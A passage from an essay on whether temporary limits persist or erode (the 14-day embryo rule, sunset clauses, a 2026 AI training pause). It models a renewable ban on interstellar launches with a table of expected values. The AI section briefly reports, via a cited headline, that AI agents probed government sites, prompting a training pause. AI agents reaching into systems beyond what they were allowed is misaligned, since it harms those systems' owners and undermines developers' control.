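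Pressure to relax the limit grew as it began to constrain research. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped it from its guidelines in May 2021 and left longer experiments to case-by-case review, according to Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*. In 2024 the British regulator, the HFEA, recommended changing the law to extend the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days after a review.

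In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor questions whether the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint, since scientists accepted it when it restricted them very little and sought an extension once it looked likely to restrict them. The timing supports her, but it is also consistent with honest reconsideration, because people had no reason to review the limit until someone could reach it. The council's plan keeps a limit in law and would require each project beyond 14 days to justify its own limit. Still, a ban on launches that everyone accepts today might meet the same pressure once the ships exist.

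Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, are the closest equivalent to renewable terms in ordinary politics. The US Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Britain's Parliament has renewed the law on military discipline since 1689 with few gaps, annually for most of that time and now through a new act every five years. Renewal has become routine, but the army still depends on Parliament's consent. These cases suggest that renewable terms can last for centuries, and that the main danger is that legislators will tire of voting and make the measure permanent.

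### Whether brief pauses grow

OpenAI provided a small test of bootstrapping in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models while the company improved its security. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

In September the company stopped again. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company said on October 23 it had restarted training after tightening security and barring internet access.

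The company paused twice, but neither pause became a long one, except perhaps for the one large run. Training resumed within about a month of the second halt. This is weak evidence against MacAskill's idea, because a single company with strong competitors was fixing specific faults and could tell when it had fixed them. His argument is about people who discover during a pause that they have more to think about, and fixing faults in a security system is unlikely to lead to that discovery.

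### A mixed design

The three designs can work together. Suppose governments agree to ban interstellar launches for at least 100 years, with votes at year 100 and every 50 years after that, and an outer limit of 1,000 years. Up to year 450, the ban continues unless 60 percent vote to end it. From year 500, it ends unless 60 percent vote to renew it. If the world were evenly split throughout, the ban would continue through the first eight votes and end at year 500. If it were still in force at year 1,000, it would end regardless of support for renewing it, and the fallback would be a division of the galaxies agreed at the start.

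The table applies the stopping formula to this design. As in the formula's main example, acting at once would secure 20 percent of the achievable value, and each year of waiting loses 0.01 percent. People are equally likely to learn at 10, 1 or 0.1 percent a year. Under the mixed design, they discover their rate and vote to stop after 100, 450 or 1,000 years, respectively. Each entry is the expected share of the achievable value.

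| Design | Fast learning | Medium learning | Slow learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of 100 years | 99% | 70% | 27% | 65% |
| Fixed term of 440 years | 96% | 95% | 46% | 79% |
| Best fixed term, about 1,080 years | 90% | 90% | 65% | 82% |
| Mixed design | 99% | 95% | 64% | 86% |
| Mixed design without an outer limit | 99% | 95% | 73% | 89% |

The outer limit lowers the average by about three points because slow learners would do better to continue for 2,200 years, but it guards against an endless reflection. If an endless reflection is worth nothing, the limit is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of one by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

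Misjudging the learning rate does more harm when it leads a civilization to stop too early than when it leads it to continue too long. Fast learners who didn't notice they had finished and continued to year 450 would get 96 percent instead of 99. Slow learners who wrongly thought they had finished at year 100 would get 27 percent instead of 64. This supports making early votes to end the reflection hard to win.

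A society used to reflecting might abolish the limit. If the chance of that starts at 1 in 100,000 a year and doubles every century, as in the earlier illustration of permanent stagnation, slow learners do best with a limit of about 650 years. The start would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, since few governments would sign a 100-year commitment at once. They could begin with a ban of a year or less, as MacAskill suggests, and use that time to negotiate the minimum term.
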